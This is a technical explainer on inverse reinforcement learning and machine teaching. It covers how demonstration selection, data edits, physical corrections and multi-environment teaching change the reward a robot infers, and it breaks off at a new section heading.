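# Inverse reinforcement learning from corrected demonstrations: how a teacher changes the reward a robot infers

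## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and how a teacher can intervene

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from examples of what they do. For example, a robot arm might have to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop. The laptop's owner wants the cup to keep well away from the laptop, stay low over the table, and arrive while the coffee is still hot. Few people could give a number for how long a detour a safe distance is worth, but most could guide the arm through the motion a few times. An IRL algorithm tries to recover that number from those few motions.

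In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour, which helps when the function is hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed that a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, pedestrians and much else. They admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Engineers mostly tweaked such functions by hand until the robot did roughly the right thing. IRL was one alternative, and large pretrained models are now another. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 methods that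 use these models to judge robot behaviour across many tasks, whereas IRL recovers a reward for one task at a time.

Early work on IRL took the demonstrations as given. In practice, a teacher supplies them and may choose which ones the robot sees, alter the recordings, or grab the robot's arm while it is moving. Any of these can change the reward the robot infers.

### Turning a motion into numbers

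A state describes everything that matters to the task at one moment. For an arm, the state is its position and velocity. A trajectory is the sequence of states the arm passes through and the actions that took it from one to the next. A demonstration is a trajectory that serves as an example of how to do the task.

A feature is a quantity that the robot can measure in any state, such as the cup's distance from the laptop. The feature count is the sum of that quantity along the whole trajectory. If the robot logs the distance five times on its way across and gets 40, 20, 10, 20 and 40 centimetres, the feature count is 130. A wider detour, at 50, 40, 35, 40 and 50 centimetres, has a count of 215.

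Winqvist, Lourenço and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning*, set up the coffee task this way, with features for subgoals such as staying near the table top and avoiding the laptop. The reward of a trajectory ξ is then a weighted sum of its feature counts:

R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ), or θ · Φ(ξ) for short.

Here Φ₁ is the count of the first feature and θ₁ is its reward weight, which expresses how much the person cares about that feature. The robot can compute every Φ, so only the weights are unknown. (Some papers, including *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, which only flips the signs.) This set-up assumes that the list of features is right. If nobody gave the robot a feature for the laptop, no choice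 of weights can make it take the laptop into account.

### People as noisy optimisers

If people always demonstrated the best possible trajectory, the robot could simply rule out every set of weights that makes some other trajectory better. But hands wobble and attention lapses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about IRL data in general: real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. So most methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better trajectories exponentially more often:

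P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · Φ) over all the trajectories the person could have chosen, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. Many papers call this the Boltzmann model, after a formula of the same form in physics. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived it as the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated feature counts on average and is otherwise as close to uniform as possible.

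The robot now looks for the weights that make the demonstrations it saw most probable. Write Φ̄ for the average feature counts of those demonstrations. Their average log-probability is

L(θ) = θ · Φ̄ − log Z(θ)

Raising one weight θᵢ a little changes the first term at the rate Φ̄ᵢ. It changes log Z at a rate equal to the feature count that the model expects, because the derivative of log Z is each trajectory's count times that trajectory's probability, summed over all trajectories. Hence

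∂L/∂θᵢ = Φ̄ᵢ − E[Φᵢ]

where E[Φᵢ] is the model's expected count under the current weights. If the demonstrations keep further from the laptop than the model expects, the laptop weight goes up, and it goes on rising until the two agree. At the maximum-likelihood weights the model's expected feature counts equal the demonstrated averages, for every feature at once.

The demonstrations enter L only through the average Φ̄, so two different sets of recordings with the same averages lead to the same reward. A teacher who alters the recordings therefore changes the inferred reward if and only if the averages change.

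A toy version of the coffee task shows by how much. Suppose the arm has only two routes, one over the laptop (feature count 0) and one around it (feature count 1), which are otherwise equally good. The model gives the route around the laptop a probability of exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)). If the person went around in 7 of 10 demonstrations, matching the average of 0.7 requires a weight of θ = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. For 8 of 10, the weight is ln 4, or about 1.39, and for 9 of 10 it is about 2.20. For 10 of 10, no finite weight fits, because the model always gives the worse route some probability. Changing one demonstration in ten can therefore raise the weight by 0.54, by 0.81 or without limit, depending on the previous average.

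### Eight years of taking the examples as given

Behaviour does not uniquely determine a reward. The early papers in the field addressed this more basic problem and did not examine where Φ̄ came from.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the person's entire policy, the rule that picks an action in every state. Jordan Alexander's 2018 explainer, The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, sets out the condition they proved. Call the action that the policy picks in each state a₁. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

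(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry,

where R lists the reward of each state, the matrices P hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for someone who follows the policy. The condition therefore requires that the demonstrated action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any alternative would. Many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes it for any policy at all, because then nothing the person does makes a difference. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and they broke the tie with heuristics: prefer the reward that separates the demonstrated action from the runner-up by the widest margin, and prefer small, sparse rewards. A third algorithm in the same paper made do with a finite set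 of observed trajectories, which is all that a robot normally gets.

Abbeel and Ng avoided this ambiguity by showing that a robot can do well under the true weights without knowing them. Their algorithm chooses weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is tiny. The result is a policy, or a mixture of policies, with nearly the same expected feature counts as the expert. If the two sets of counts are within a distance ε of each other, the robot's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most ε for any true weights no larger than a fixed bound. The proof does not depend on recovering the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng said that their algorithm may never do so.

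Many policies can match the same feature counts, and the maximum-entropy model above selects one. Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type and left turns. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72.4% for a baseline that always predicted the fastest route. Before training, the researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They meant this as data cleaning rather than teaching, but under feature matching, discarding trips whose average features differ from the rest shifts the inferred reward, whatever the reason.

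A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had inferred a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. The learner starts with a prior distribution and updates it with each observed action. The noise model also differs, applying the exponential rule to each action separately. The probability of an action grows with exp(αQ), where Q is the total reward still available after that action if the person acts optimally from then on, and α represents the learner's confidence in the person's competence.

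The same demonstrations can support different rewards, depending on whether the robot assumes that human error occurs in whole trajectories or in single actions. Ziebart and colleagues gave the example of three equally good routes from A to B. Their path model gives each route a probability of one third. An action-by-action model gives one route a half and the other two a quarter each, because those two share a first turn and split its probability.

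All of this work assumes that the person performs the task well, or nearly so, as if no robot were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) later named this assumption "demonstration by expert". A person who knows that a robot is watching might do something more useful.

### Selection, edits and physical corrections

Suppose the person's true weight in the toy coffee task is ln 4, or about 1.39. In the long run, this person goes around the laptop on four trips out of five. By chance, they do so in only seven of the ten recorded demonstrations, so the robot's estimate of 0.85 is too low. A teacher can correct it in several ways.

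One way to intervene is selection, where the teacher chooses which genuine demonstrations the robot sees. Showing four of the trips around the laptop and one of the trips over it brings the average to 0.8 and the estimate to ln 4. In a scheme by Cakmak and Lopes (2012), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise, the teacher instead chooses the starting states that leave the learner least uncertain about the reward, and an expert performs the best trajectory from each. To select well, a teacher needs a good idea of the intended reward and of how the learner draws its conclusions. The teacher also needs suitable demonstrations to choose from. If all ten recorded trips had gone over the laptop, no selection among them could teach the robot to avoid it.

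A teacher who can alter the recordings before the robot sees them does not face that restriction. Changing one trip over the laptop into a trip around it makes eight out of ten, and the estimate is again ln 4. Changing two would raise the estimate too far, to 2.20. In Winqvist and colleagues' formulation, the teacher knows the true weights, sees all the original data, and searches for the altered data set that brings the learner's estimate as close as possible to the truth, within a budget that limits how much may change. They include the budget because expert knowledge may be expensive and because the more observations a teacher changes, the more likely someone is to notice. The teacher must also know the rule by which the learner turns data into weights in order to tell a helpful edit from a harmful one.

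This requires the teacher to know a lot. A teacher who has the true weights could enter them into the robot directly, so edits make most sense where the teacher can change the learner's data but not its parameters.

A person can physically correct a robot while it is moving, for example by pushing its arm aside as it starts to pass over the laptop. Older control methods treated such a push as a disturbance, and the arm returned to its planned path as soon as the person let go. In 2017 Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed that the robot should treat the push as evidence that its reward was wrong. The robot assumes that the person is noisily rational in pushing, just as in demonstrating, and shifts its weights towards the features of the motion that the person seems to want. The person has to know what a good motion looks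 like and which way to push to get one, but doesn't have to choose values for θ or understand the learning algorithm, so this kind of teaching suits people who are not engineers.

Winqvist and colleagues distinguish the last two approaches by what the teacher changes. A physical correction changes the robot's action, while an edit changes the data the robot learns from, so the edited trajectory need not have physically taken place.

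### Two ways to measure the remaining error

Researchers measure how close the teacher got in two quite different ways, and Ramachandran and Amir defined a version of each. The first is the distance between the estimated reward and the true one. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is usually the distance between weights, ‖θ − θ̂‖, where θ is the true weights and θ̂ is the robot's estimate. Winqvist and colleagues have their teacher minimise this distance. The second is lost reward, or regret, which is the score of the best possible behaviour minus the score of the robot's behaviour, both calculated with the true weights.

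The two can disagree badly. Suppose the true weights are 2 for distance from the laptop and 1 for staying low, and the robot infers 4 and 2. The distance between the weights is √5, about 2.2, which is as large as the true weight vector itself. Yet the lost reward is zero. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the reward of every trajectory by that constant, so the best trajectory stays the best. (Scaling is only the simplest case; all the rewards that make the same behaviour optimal in a task form a reward equivalence class.)

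Now suppose the true weights are 1.1 and 0.9 and the estimates are 0.9 and 1.1. The distance between them is only 0.28, but this error can still make the robot choose the worse route. If one route has feature counts of 10 and 0 and the other has counts of 0 and 10, the robot takes the second, which is worth 9 under the true weights, while the first is worth 11.

The scale of the weights does not affect which trajectory is best, but in the noisily rational model it determines how reliably a person picks that trajectory. In the toy task, doubling the weight from ln 4 to 2 ln 4 raises the predicted share of trips around the laptop from 4 in 5 to 16 in 17. However, the data cannot distinguish large weights from a careful demonstrator. In Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, doubling every reward and halving the confidence parameter α gives exactly the same probabilities, so the learner can fix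 the scale only by assuming a value for α.

Lost reward, or regret, measures the effect of what the robot does, but only on a particular task. A robot with the wrong weights can lose no reward on a table where only one route is open, and a good deal on the next table, where the arm has to weigh the laptop against the height of the cup. Ramachandran and Amir count transfer among the main reasons to learn a reward, since the robot can work out new behaviour from the old reward when its surroundings change. For a robot that will meet new tables, the direction of the weight vector is what matters, and regret on the training table is a poor guide to it.

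Both measures also require the true reward, which nobody knows when the teacher is a real person. In their user study, Bajcsy and colleagues could not know what each participant wanted from the arm, so they set the objective themselves, demonstrated the desired motion, and asked participants to correct the robot towards it.

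## 2012 to 2019: teachers choose which demonstrations to show

A teacher wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer shaded roads on the way. The teacher can start the demonstration at A, B or C on the map, and would drive flawlessly from any of them. The robot would learn nothing from a drive that starts at B, and from C it would learn only whether the teacher prefers short roads to long ones. From A, the teacher can choose a shaded road over an unshaded one, so the robot can infer the preference for shade.

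*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) used this map to motivate an algorithm that chooses demonstrations for an IRL learner. Researchers in algorithmic teaching had long looked for the smallest set of examples that identifies a concept, but only for classification, where each example is a single labelled item. A drive is a sequence of decisions, and how much the learner can infer from it depends on the alternatives at each decision.

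### How one choice rules out weights

The method assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. If the person takes action a in state s, then a must be at least as good as any other action b. Let μ(s, a) be the expected feature counts, with later ones discounted, for someone who takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. The learner can then conclude that

θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every alternative b.

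This is Ng and Russell's optimality condition from 2000, rewritten in terms of feature weights and applied only to the states the person visited. Under the noisily rational model, the probability of any reward that violates one of these inequalities approaches zero as the learner's confidence in the person grows.

Each inequality limits the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. After several demonstrations, the learner is left with the weights that lie in all the half-spaces.

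In the coffee robot example, θ₁ is the weight for distance from the laptop and θ₂ is the weight for staying low over the table, each between −1 and 1. Suppose the arm can start in three positions, with two possible routes from each.

| Start | Route the person takes | Constraint on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Left | One more unit of distance, rather than one more unit of lowness | θ₁ ≥ θ₂ |
| Middle | The lower of two routes that are equally far from the laptop | θ₂ ≥ 0 |
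| Right | The farther of two routes that are equally low | θ₁ ≥ 0 |

Any one of these demonstrations rules out half of the possible weights, but some pairs rule out more than others. Demonstrations from the left and middle starts together leave one eighth of the original square, the triangle where 0 ≤ θ₂ ≤ θ₁. Those from the left and right starts leave three eighths.

Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm makes this comparison by sampling. It draws many random weight vectors, counts the fraction that satisfy all the constraints so far, adds whichever demonstration lowers that fraction most, and repeats. Because the method is greedy, it can use more demonstrations than necessary. If it breaks the initial three-way tie in favour of the right start, it will add the middle one next, leaving a quarter of the square, and will still need the left one to get down to an eighth. Two demonstrations would have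 been enough. The shortfall is limited because a demonstration never removes more weights late in the lesson than it would have removed early on. For problems with this property, the greedy choice removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would remove. In this coffee lesson, the first two picks remove three quarters of the square, while the best two remove seven eighths.

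Cakmak and Lopes tested the method on four navigation tasks, using two small grid maps. In two of the tasks the robot had to reach a star across light and dark terrain, and in the other two it could go to either of two targets. Demonstrations from random starting squares were also optimal, but the learner needed about 16 times as many of them as selected ones to perform similarly in the terrain tasks, and about 8 times as many in the others. The selected starts lay near points where two routes were almost equally good. For example, when dark squares carried a larger penalty than light ones, the algorithm started the robot where the long light road was only slightly better than the short dark one. A choice between nearly equal routes limits the possible relative weights of two features much more tightly than an easy choice, which is compatible with almost any weights.

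### People as selectors

People can do this too, though few do it unprompted. Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each of them one of the four tasks. Participants clicked on a starting square and the software drew the optimal path from there, so the experiment tested how they selected demonstrations, regardless of how well they could drive.

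Half of the participants were asked only to choose the most informative paths, and 5 of these 40 found an optimal set of demonstrations. The other half also read advice to show all the types of terrain and to start where the alternatives are also good options, because a path reveals little when its alternatives are obviously bad. In this group, 17 found an optimal set.

The advice helped least on the easiest task. When all terrain took the same energy to cross, unguided teachers failed to rule out 34% of the possible weights on average, and guided teachers 31%. When dark terrain took ten times as much energy, the figures were 54% and 30%. Even the guided teachers did far worse than the algorithm, whose own choice ruled out all but 0.06%. Some assumed that the longest path must be the most informative, and others started right next to the goal.

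Each group had only ten people, so the statistical evidence is weak. Only one of the four differences in remaining uncertainty is significant at the 5% level, and the paper is inconsistent about which one. In the results table it is the task with penalized dark terrain, but in the text it is the task with two equal targets. The guided group did better on all four tasks, which is more persuasive than any single comparison.

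### From volume to a checklist

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) uses a small grid to illustrate a flaw in measuring progress by volume. Suppose two actions, a and b, are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both. The learner concludes that a is at least as good as b and vice versa, so the two must be exactly equal. The surviving weights now lie on a flat sheet, which has no volume. The algorithm therefore reports zero uncertainty and stops, even if the learner cannot tell which weights on the sheet are right. Volumes are also hard to estimate when there are many features, and a small volume does not guarantee a small loss of reward.

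Brown and Niekum replaced the volume with a checklist. They first work out every constraint that the teacher's full policy implies, and then look for the fewest demonstrations that supply all of them. They call the method Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT, after the classic problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. It has five steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights, and from it the expected feature counts μ(s, a) for every state and action. These obey a simple recursion: the count from here is the feature value here plus the discounted count from the next state.
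2. Write down the half-space constraint for every state, every optimal action and every alternative.
3. Delete the redundant constraints. To test one, set it aside and use linear programming to check whether any weights that satisfy the rest could violate it. If none can, it adds nothing.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from each possible starting state, and note which of the remaining constraints each one supplies.
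5. Pick the candidate that supplies the most missing constraints, and repeat until none are missing.

In the coffee example, step 3 deletes θ₁ ≥ 0 because it follows from θ₁ ≥ θ₂ and θ₂ ≥ 0. SCOT therefore never selects a demonstration from the right start, and it always finishes in two demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum's own example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell is the goal, the top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. Starting from the top right, the robot can cut through the grey cell or go around by the bottom row, and the teacher's policy goes around. With a discount of γ = 0.9, this choice implies

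θ_white (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ θ_white + γθ_grey + γ²θ_white,

which simplifies to (1 + γ² + γ³) θ_white ≥ θ_grey, or 2.539 θ_white ≥ θ_grey. One other constraint survives step 3, namely θ_white ≤ 0, since a robot that enjoyed white cells would never hurry to the goal. Put together, the grey cell must be at least 2.539 times as unpleasant as a white one. A single demonstration from the top right supplies both constraints. Brown and Niekum compare it with a demonstration from a less useful cell, which shows that neither colour is pleasant and that grey is no better than white, but leaves open the possibility that the two are equally bad.

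They then tested the methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells, with eight features. Each demonstration was one action in one state. An IRL algorithm inferred the reward from these demonstrations, and they counted the states where the resulting policy took a wrong action.

| Method | Actions shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Time to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 s |
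| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 s |
| SCOT, keeping redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 s |

SCOT was roughly 600 to 10,000 times faster than the volume method. The volume method used no more demonstrations than SCOT, but it stopped too early and left the learner with a poor policy. Deleting redundant constraints cut the lesson to about a quarter of its length with almost no loss of accuracy. With about the same number of examples as random choice, SCOT left the learner with one fifteenth as many wrong actions.

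Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest teaching set if the demonstrations contain no errors and the learner uses one of three common IRL methods, including the Bayesian one. The standard theorem about greedy covering supports a slightly different claim, that after any number of picks, SCOT has supplied at least 63% of the constraints that the best choice of that many demonstrations could supply. The standard bound on the number of demonstrations needed to finish the list is looser, and grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

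SCOT requires a teacher who already knows the true reward, so it is not much use for finding out what somebody wants. It is more useful as a benchmark for active IRL, in which the learner chooses the states where it asks for demonstrations. Brown and Niekum compared three active strategies with SCOT on 100 random grids. Asking about the states where the learner was least sure of the right action ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where the learner risked the largest loss came close to SCOT, so better questions could have added little in those grids.

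Both selection algorithms choose all the demonstrations in advance, without watching the learner's progress as some teachers do. The learner also doesn't know that a teacher picked the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum showed that a learner who does know this can infer more from them, though a learner who is wrong about how the teacher picked them can be misled.

### The limit of a single task

When SCOT finishes, the learner has every constraint available from the task. The weights that satisfy all of them form the task's reward equivalence class, which Brown and Niekum call the behavioural equivalence class. They aimed for this class because behaviour alone cannot identify the true reward.

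For the coffee robot, the class is the triangle 0 ≤ θ₂ ≤ θ₁. It contains the weights (1, 0.1), for someone who hardly cares whether the cup stays low, and (1, 0.9), for someone who cares about that almost as much as about the laptop. These two people would behave identically on the original table.

On a new table, a detour takes the robot one unit farther from the laptop but gives up two units of lowness. With weights (1, 0.1), the detour is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot should take it. With weights (1, 0.9), it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the robot should not. If the first weights are the true ones but the robot has learned the second, it skips the detour and loses 0.8 of reward per trip. It lost nothing on the old table, though the distance between the true and learned weights was also 0.8 there.

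No cleverer choice of demonstrations on the old table could have prevented this, because the two people would have given the same ones. With error-free demonstrations, a perfect selector in one task can convey only a reward equivalence class. (A fallible demonstrator would give away more, oddly enough, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much worse the worse route is.)

But a single demonstration on the new table cuts the triangle in half along the line θ₂ = θ₁/2. A table that trades one unit of distance for four units of lowness would test whether θ₂/θ₁ is above or below a quarter. Demonstrations on ten well-chosen tables would determine the ratio to within about a thousandth.

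### Changing the task

Amin, Jiang and Singh built a theory on this idea in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A person faces a series of tasks, and the reward in each is θ + R, where R is the known reward for that task and θ is the person's unknown reward, which stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, R might reward completing a parallel park, while θ rewards not boxing in the neighbours.

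They proved that two versions of θ lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant added to all states, which is harmless. Multiplying θ by a positive number would not change the optimal behaviour if θ were the whole reward, but it can here, because R has a fixed scale and a larger θ outweighs it more often.

If the learner may choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. Amin and colleagues use an artificial world in which the person, in each state, either stays forever or moves to a reference state worth zero. The learner sets R for each state. The person stays only if θ + R is at least zero there and leaves only if it is at most zero, so either choice halves the range of possible values of θ. One demonstration shows the choice in every state, so the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states. It grows as log(1/ε),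 where ε is the permitted error in θ. If every value of θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate each to within 0.01.

With a single task, by contrast, even infinitely many demonstrations would not determine the reward. But the result relies on strong assumptions. The robot must be able to rearrange the world at will, which few people would allow, and it must see the person's complete behaviour in each task rather than a few trajectories.

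Amin and colleagues also studied the case where the environment sets the tasks, possibly in the worst order for the learner. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every value of θ consistent with the demonstrations so far, and acts as if its centre were the true θ. Each such mistake produces a half-space constraint that cuts through the centre, and the learner draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around the remaining region. The number of mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown weights. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε) mistakes.

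This result bounds the lost reward but guarantees nothing about the weights. If the same task keeps repeating, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes, and learns nothing more about θ. Varying only R in a fixed environment can also fail to reveal θ. If all the available behaviours have the same total for some feature, no task reward will show how much the person cares about that feature.

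### Which environments, and how many

Later work dropped the adjustable task reward and studied what a learner can gain from seeing the same preferences in different environments. Most of it assumes that the demonstrator is noisy in a known way, so how often they choose each action is also informative. Even then, one environment is not enough to identify the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. Roughly, the learner can add a bonus for being in a state and deduct its expected value from the actions that lead there without changing any decision.

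The deductions depend on where each action leads, so a bonus scheme that cancels out in one environment usually fails to cancel in another. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) uses this to give an exact test for two experts with the same reward. Each environment contributes one unknown per state, which makes 2|S| unknowns for |S| states. The experts' behaviour supplies linear equations between them. If the matrix of those equations has rank 2|S| − 1, the only remaining unknown is the harmless constant. If the rank is lower, the reward stays ambiguous.

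The test can fail no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens when part of the state, such as the weather or a stock price, evolves regardless of anyone's actions and the reward can be any function of state and action. Restricting the reward to a short list of features makes it easier to identify, but requires trusting that the list is right.

Passing the rank test is also not enough in practice, because the test assumes perfect knowledge of both experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a counterexample with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. The two environments pass the rank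 test, yet the negative of the true reward explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly, because neither expert could do much to change the outcome. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a robot with the negated reward heads for the wrong state and loses about 4.81 units of reward. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of how strongly two environments differ. It is based on the angles between the sets of rewards that each environment leaves ambiguous, and the learner needs fewer demonstrations when these angles are larger.

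A learner with only one source environment can still limit the error it carries into a new one. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) solve the equations for both environments together. The simpler procedure, estimating the reward in the source environment and then planning with it in the new one, passes on every error in the estimate. They proved that the joint solution removes the leading effect of one source of error, and results from a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the comparison. Their method reduces estimation error but adds no information about preferences that were not tested in the source environment.

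The learner can also pick its environments, as in Amin and colleagues' binary search, but from a realistic set of options. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner chooses a sequence of environments for the expert to act in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) added guarantees. Its learner first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly chooses the one that should reveal most about the weights it knows least well. After n rounds, the worst-case regret across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. This rate does not depend on the number of environments, although the length of the first pass does.

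In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the initial tour that the proof requires needed about 60 to catch up, so the tour seems unnecessary here. The mazes the learner chose most often included some with no solution. When walls block all the goals, the simulated expert wanders at random, and the learner can conclude that no reachable square is better than another. A teacher who showed only successful runs would never provide that evidence.

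For an environment outside the available set, Villin and colleagues also quantified a second term in the regret that no number of demonstrations can shrink. This term comes from combinations of reward weights that matter in the new environment but that none of the available environments test. Their results cover small environments with a finite number of states and a reward that is linear in known features.

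*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to several environments. It first proves that a single task limits what the robot can learn even if the teacher may also compare any two trajectories, stop the robot or correct it, as often as it likes. If a second environment can produce differences in feature counts that the first cannot, some false weights remain consistent with all possible feedback in the first. For instance, on a table where every route is equally low, no feedback can reveal how much the owner cares about lowness.

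Their algorithm lists the constraints available across all the training environments, greedily chooses environments until together they cover the full list, and then greedily chooses feedback within those environments to cover it again. They tested it in two simulated domains, one made up of grid worlds and one with lava to avoid. In each domain, they generated 50 environments with the same reward and held back ten for testing. The algorithm's chosen feedback gave zero regret on the unseen grid worlds and close to zero in the lava domain, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left clearly higher regret in both. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, the teacher used an average of 4.3 grid worlds and 5.5 lava worlds.

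These numbers are encouragingly small, but the test conditions were easy. The simulated teacher knew the true reward and made no mistakes, and the test environments came from the same generator as the training ones. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human teachers and continuous movement, which a real arm carrying coffee would involve, to future work.

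## 2016 to 2024: teachers adapt to the learner

SCOT and the other selection algorithms choose among optimal demonstrations and fix the lesson in advance. Human teachers often depart from optimal behaviour and adapt the lesson as they go. A driving instructor may exaggerate a glance in the mirror so that the student notices it, and will spend the next lesson on parking if the student has just hit a kerb. From 2016 onwards, researchers worked out when an IRL teacher should do the same, and how much the teacher has to know about the learner.

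### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled teaching as a game between a human and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The two act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows its weights θ, and the robot starts with a prior distribution over them. The robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences without acquiring them. For example, if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

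Because the payoff is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, with no separate reward for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the pair can play optimally even if the robot tracks only the current state and its belief about θ. They also proved that an optimal human will sometimes perform the task badly on purpose.

Their example is a workshop that makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, either two of one kind or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

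Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects such an expert can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. If every value was equally likely at the start, its average estimate of θ is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have estimated 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have lost 0.02 on the first turn and gained 4.1 on the second.

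In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, the two plans tie because 92 staples at 51/92 each are worth 51, the same as 51 of each kind. An expert who ignores the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Feature matching gives teachers another reason to depart from the best behaviour. In the toy coffee task, a flawless expert would never take the cup over the laptop, but has to do so on one trip in five to teach a maximum-entropy learner a weight of ln 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing a single demonstration ξ:

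maximise θ · Φ(ξ) − η‖Φ_θ − Φ(ξ)‖²

Here Φ_θ is the average feature count the robot would expect from a person with weights θ, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to get close to Φ_θ.

They tested the rule on a simulated grid where each feature measured closeness to a fixed point. The simulated human steered for the first half, then the robot took over from a random position. In the paper's illustration, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive demonstration visited both good areas on the map.

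The experiment used 500 random sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. Instructive demonstrations beat expert ones on regret, on the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and on a comparison of the trajectories that the two rewards predict. The F statistic, which is around 1 when a method makes no difference, was above 962 for all three. The three measures were only loosely correlated, which is another reason to state which kind of remaining error a result refers to.

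A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from a demonstration. If it assumes the human acts perfectly, it predicts the same path for many different reward weights, so a demonstration can't show which weights are right.

The human in these tests was an algorithm with an exact model of how the robot would interpret each step. Real people seem to adapt as well. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues), a 2016 conference paper posted online again in 2026, participants in two experiments behaved differently when teaching a task than when just doing it. Standard IRL algorithms learned better from the teaching demonstrations, even though they are designed for demonstrators who aren't trying to teach.

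### One demonstration at a time

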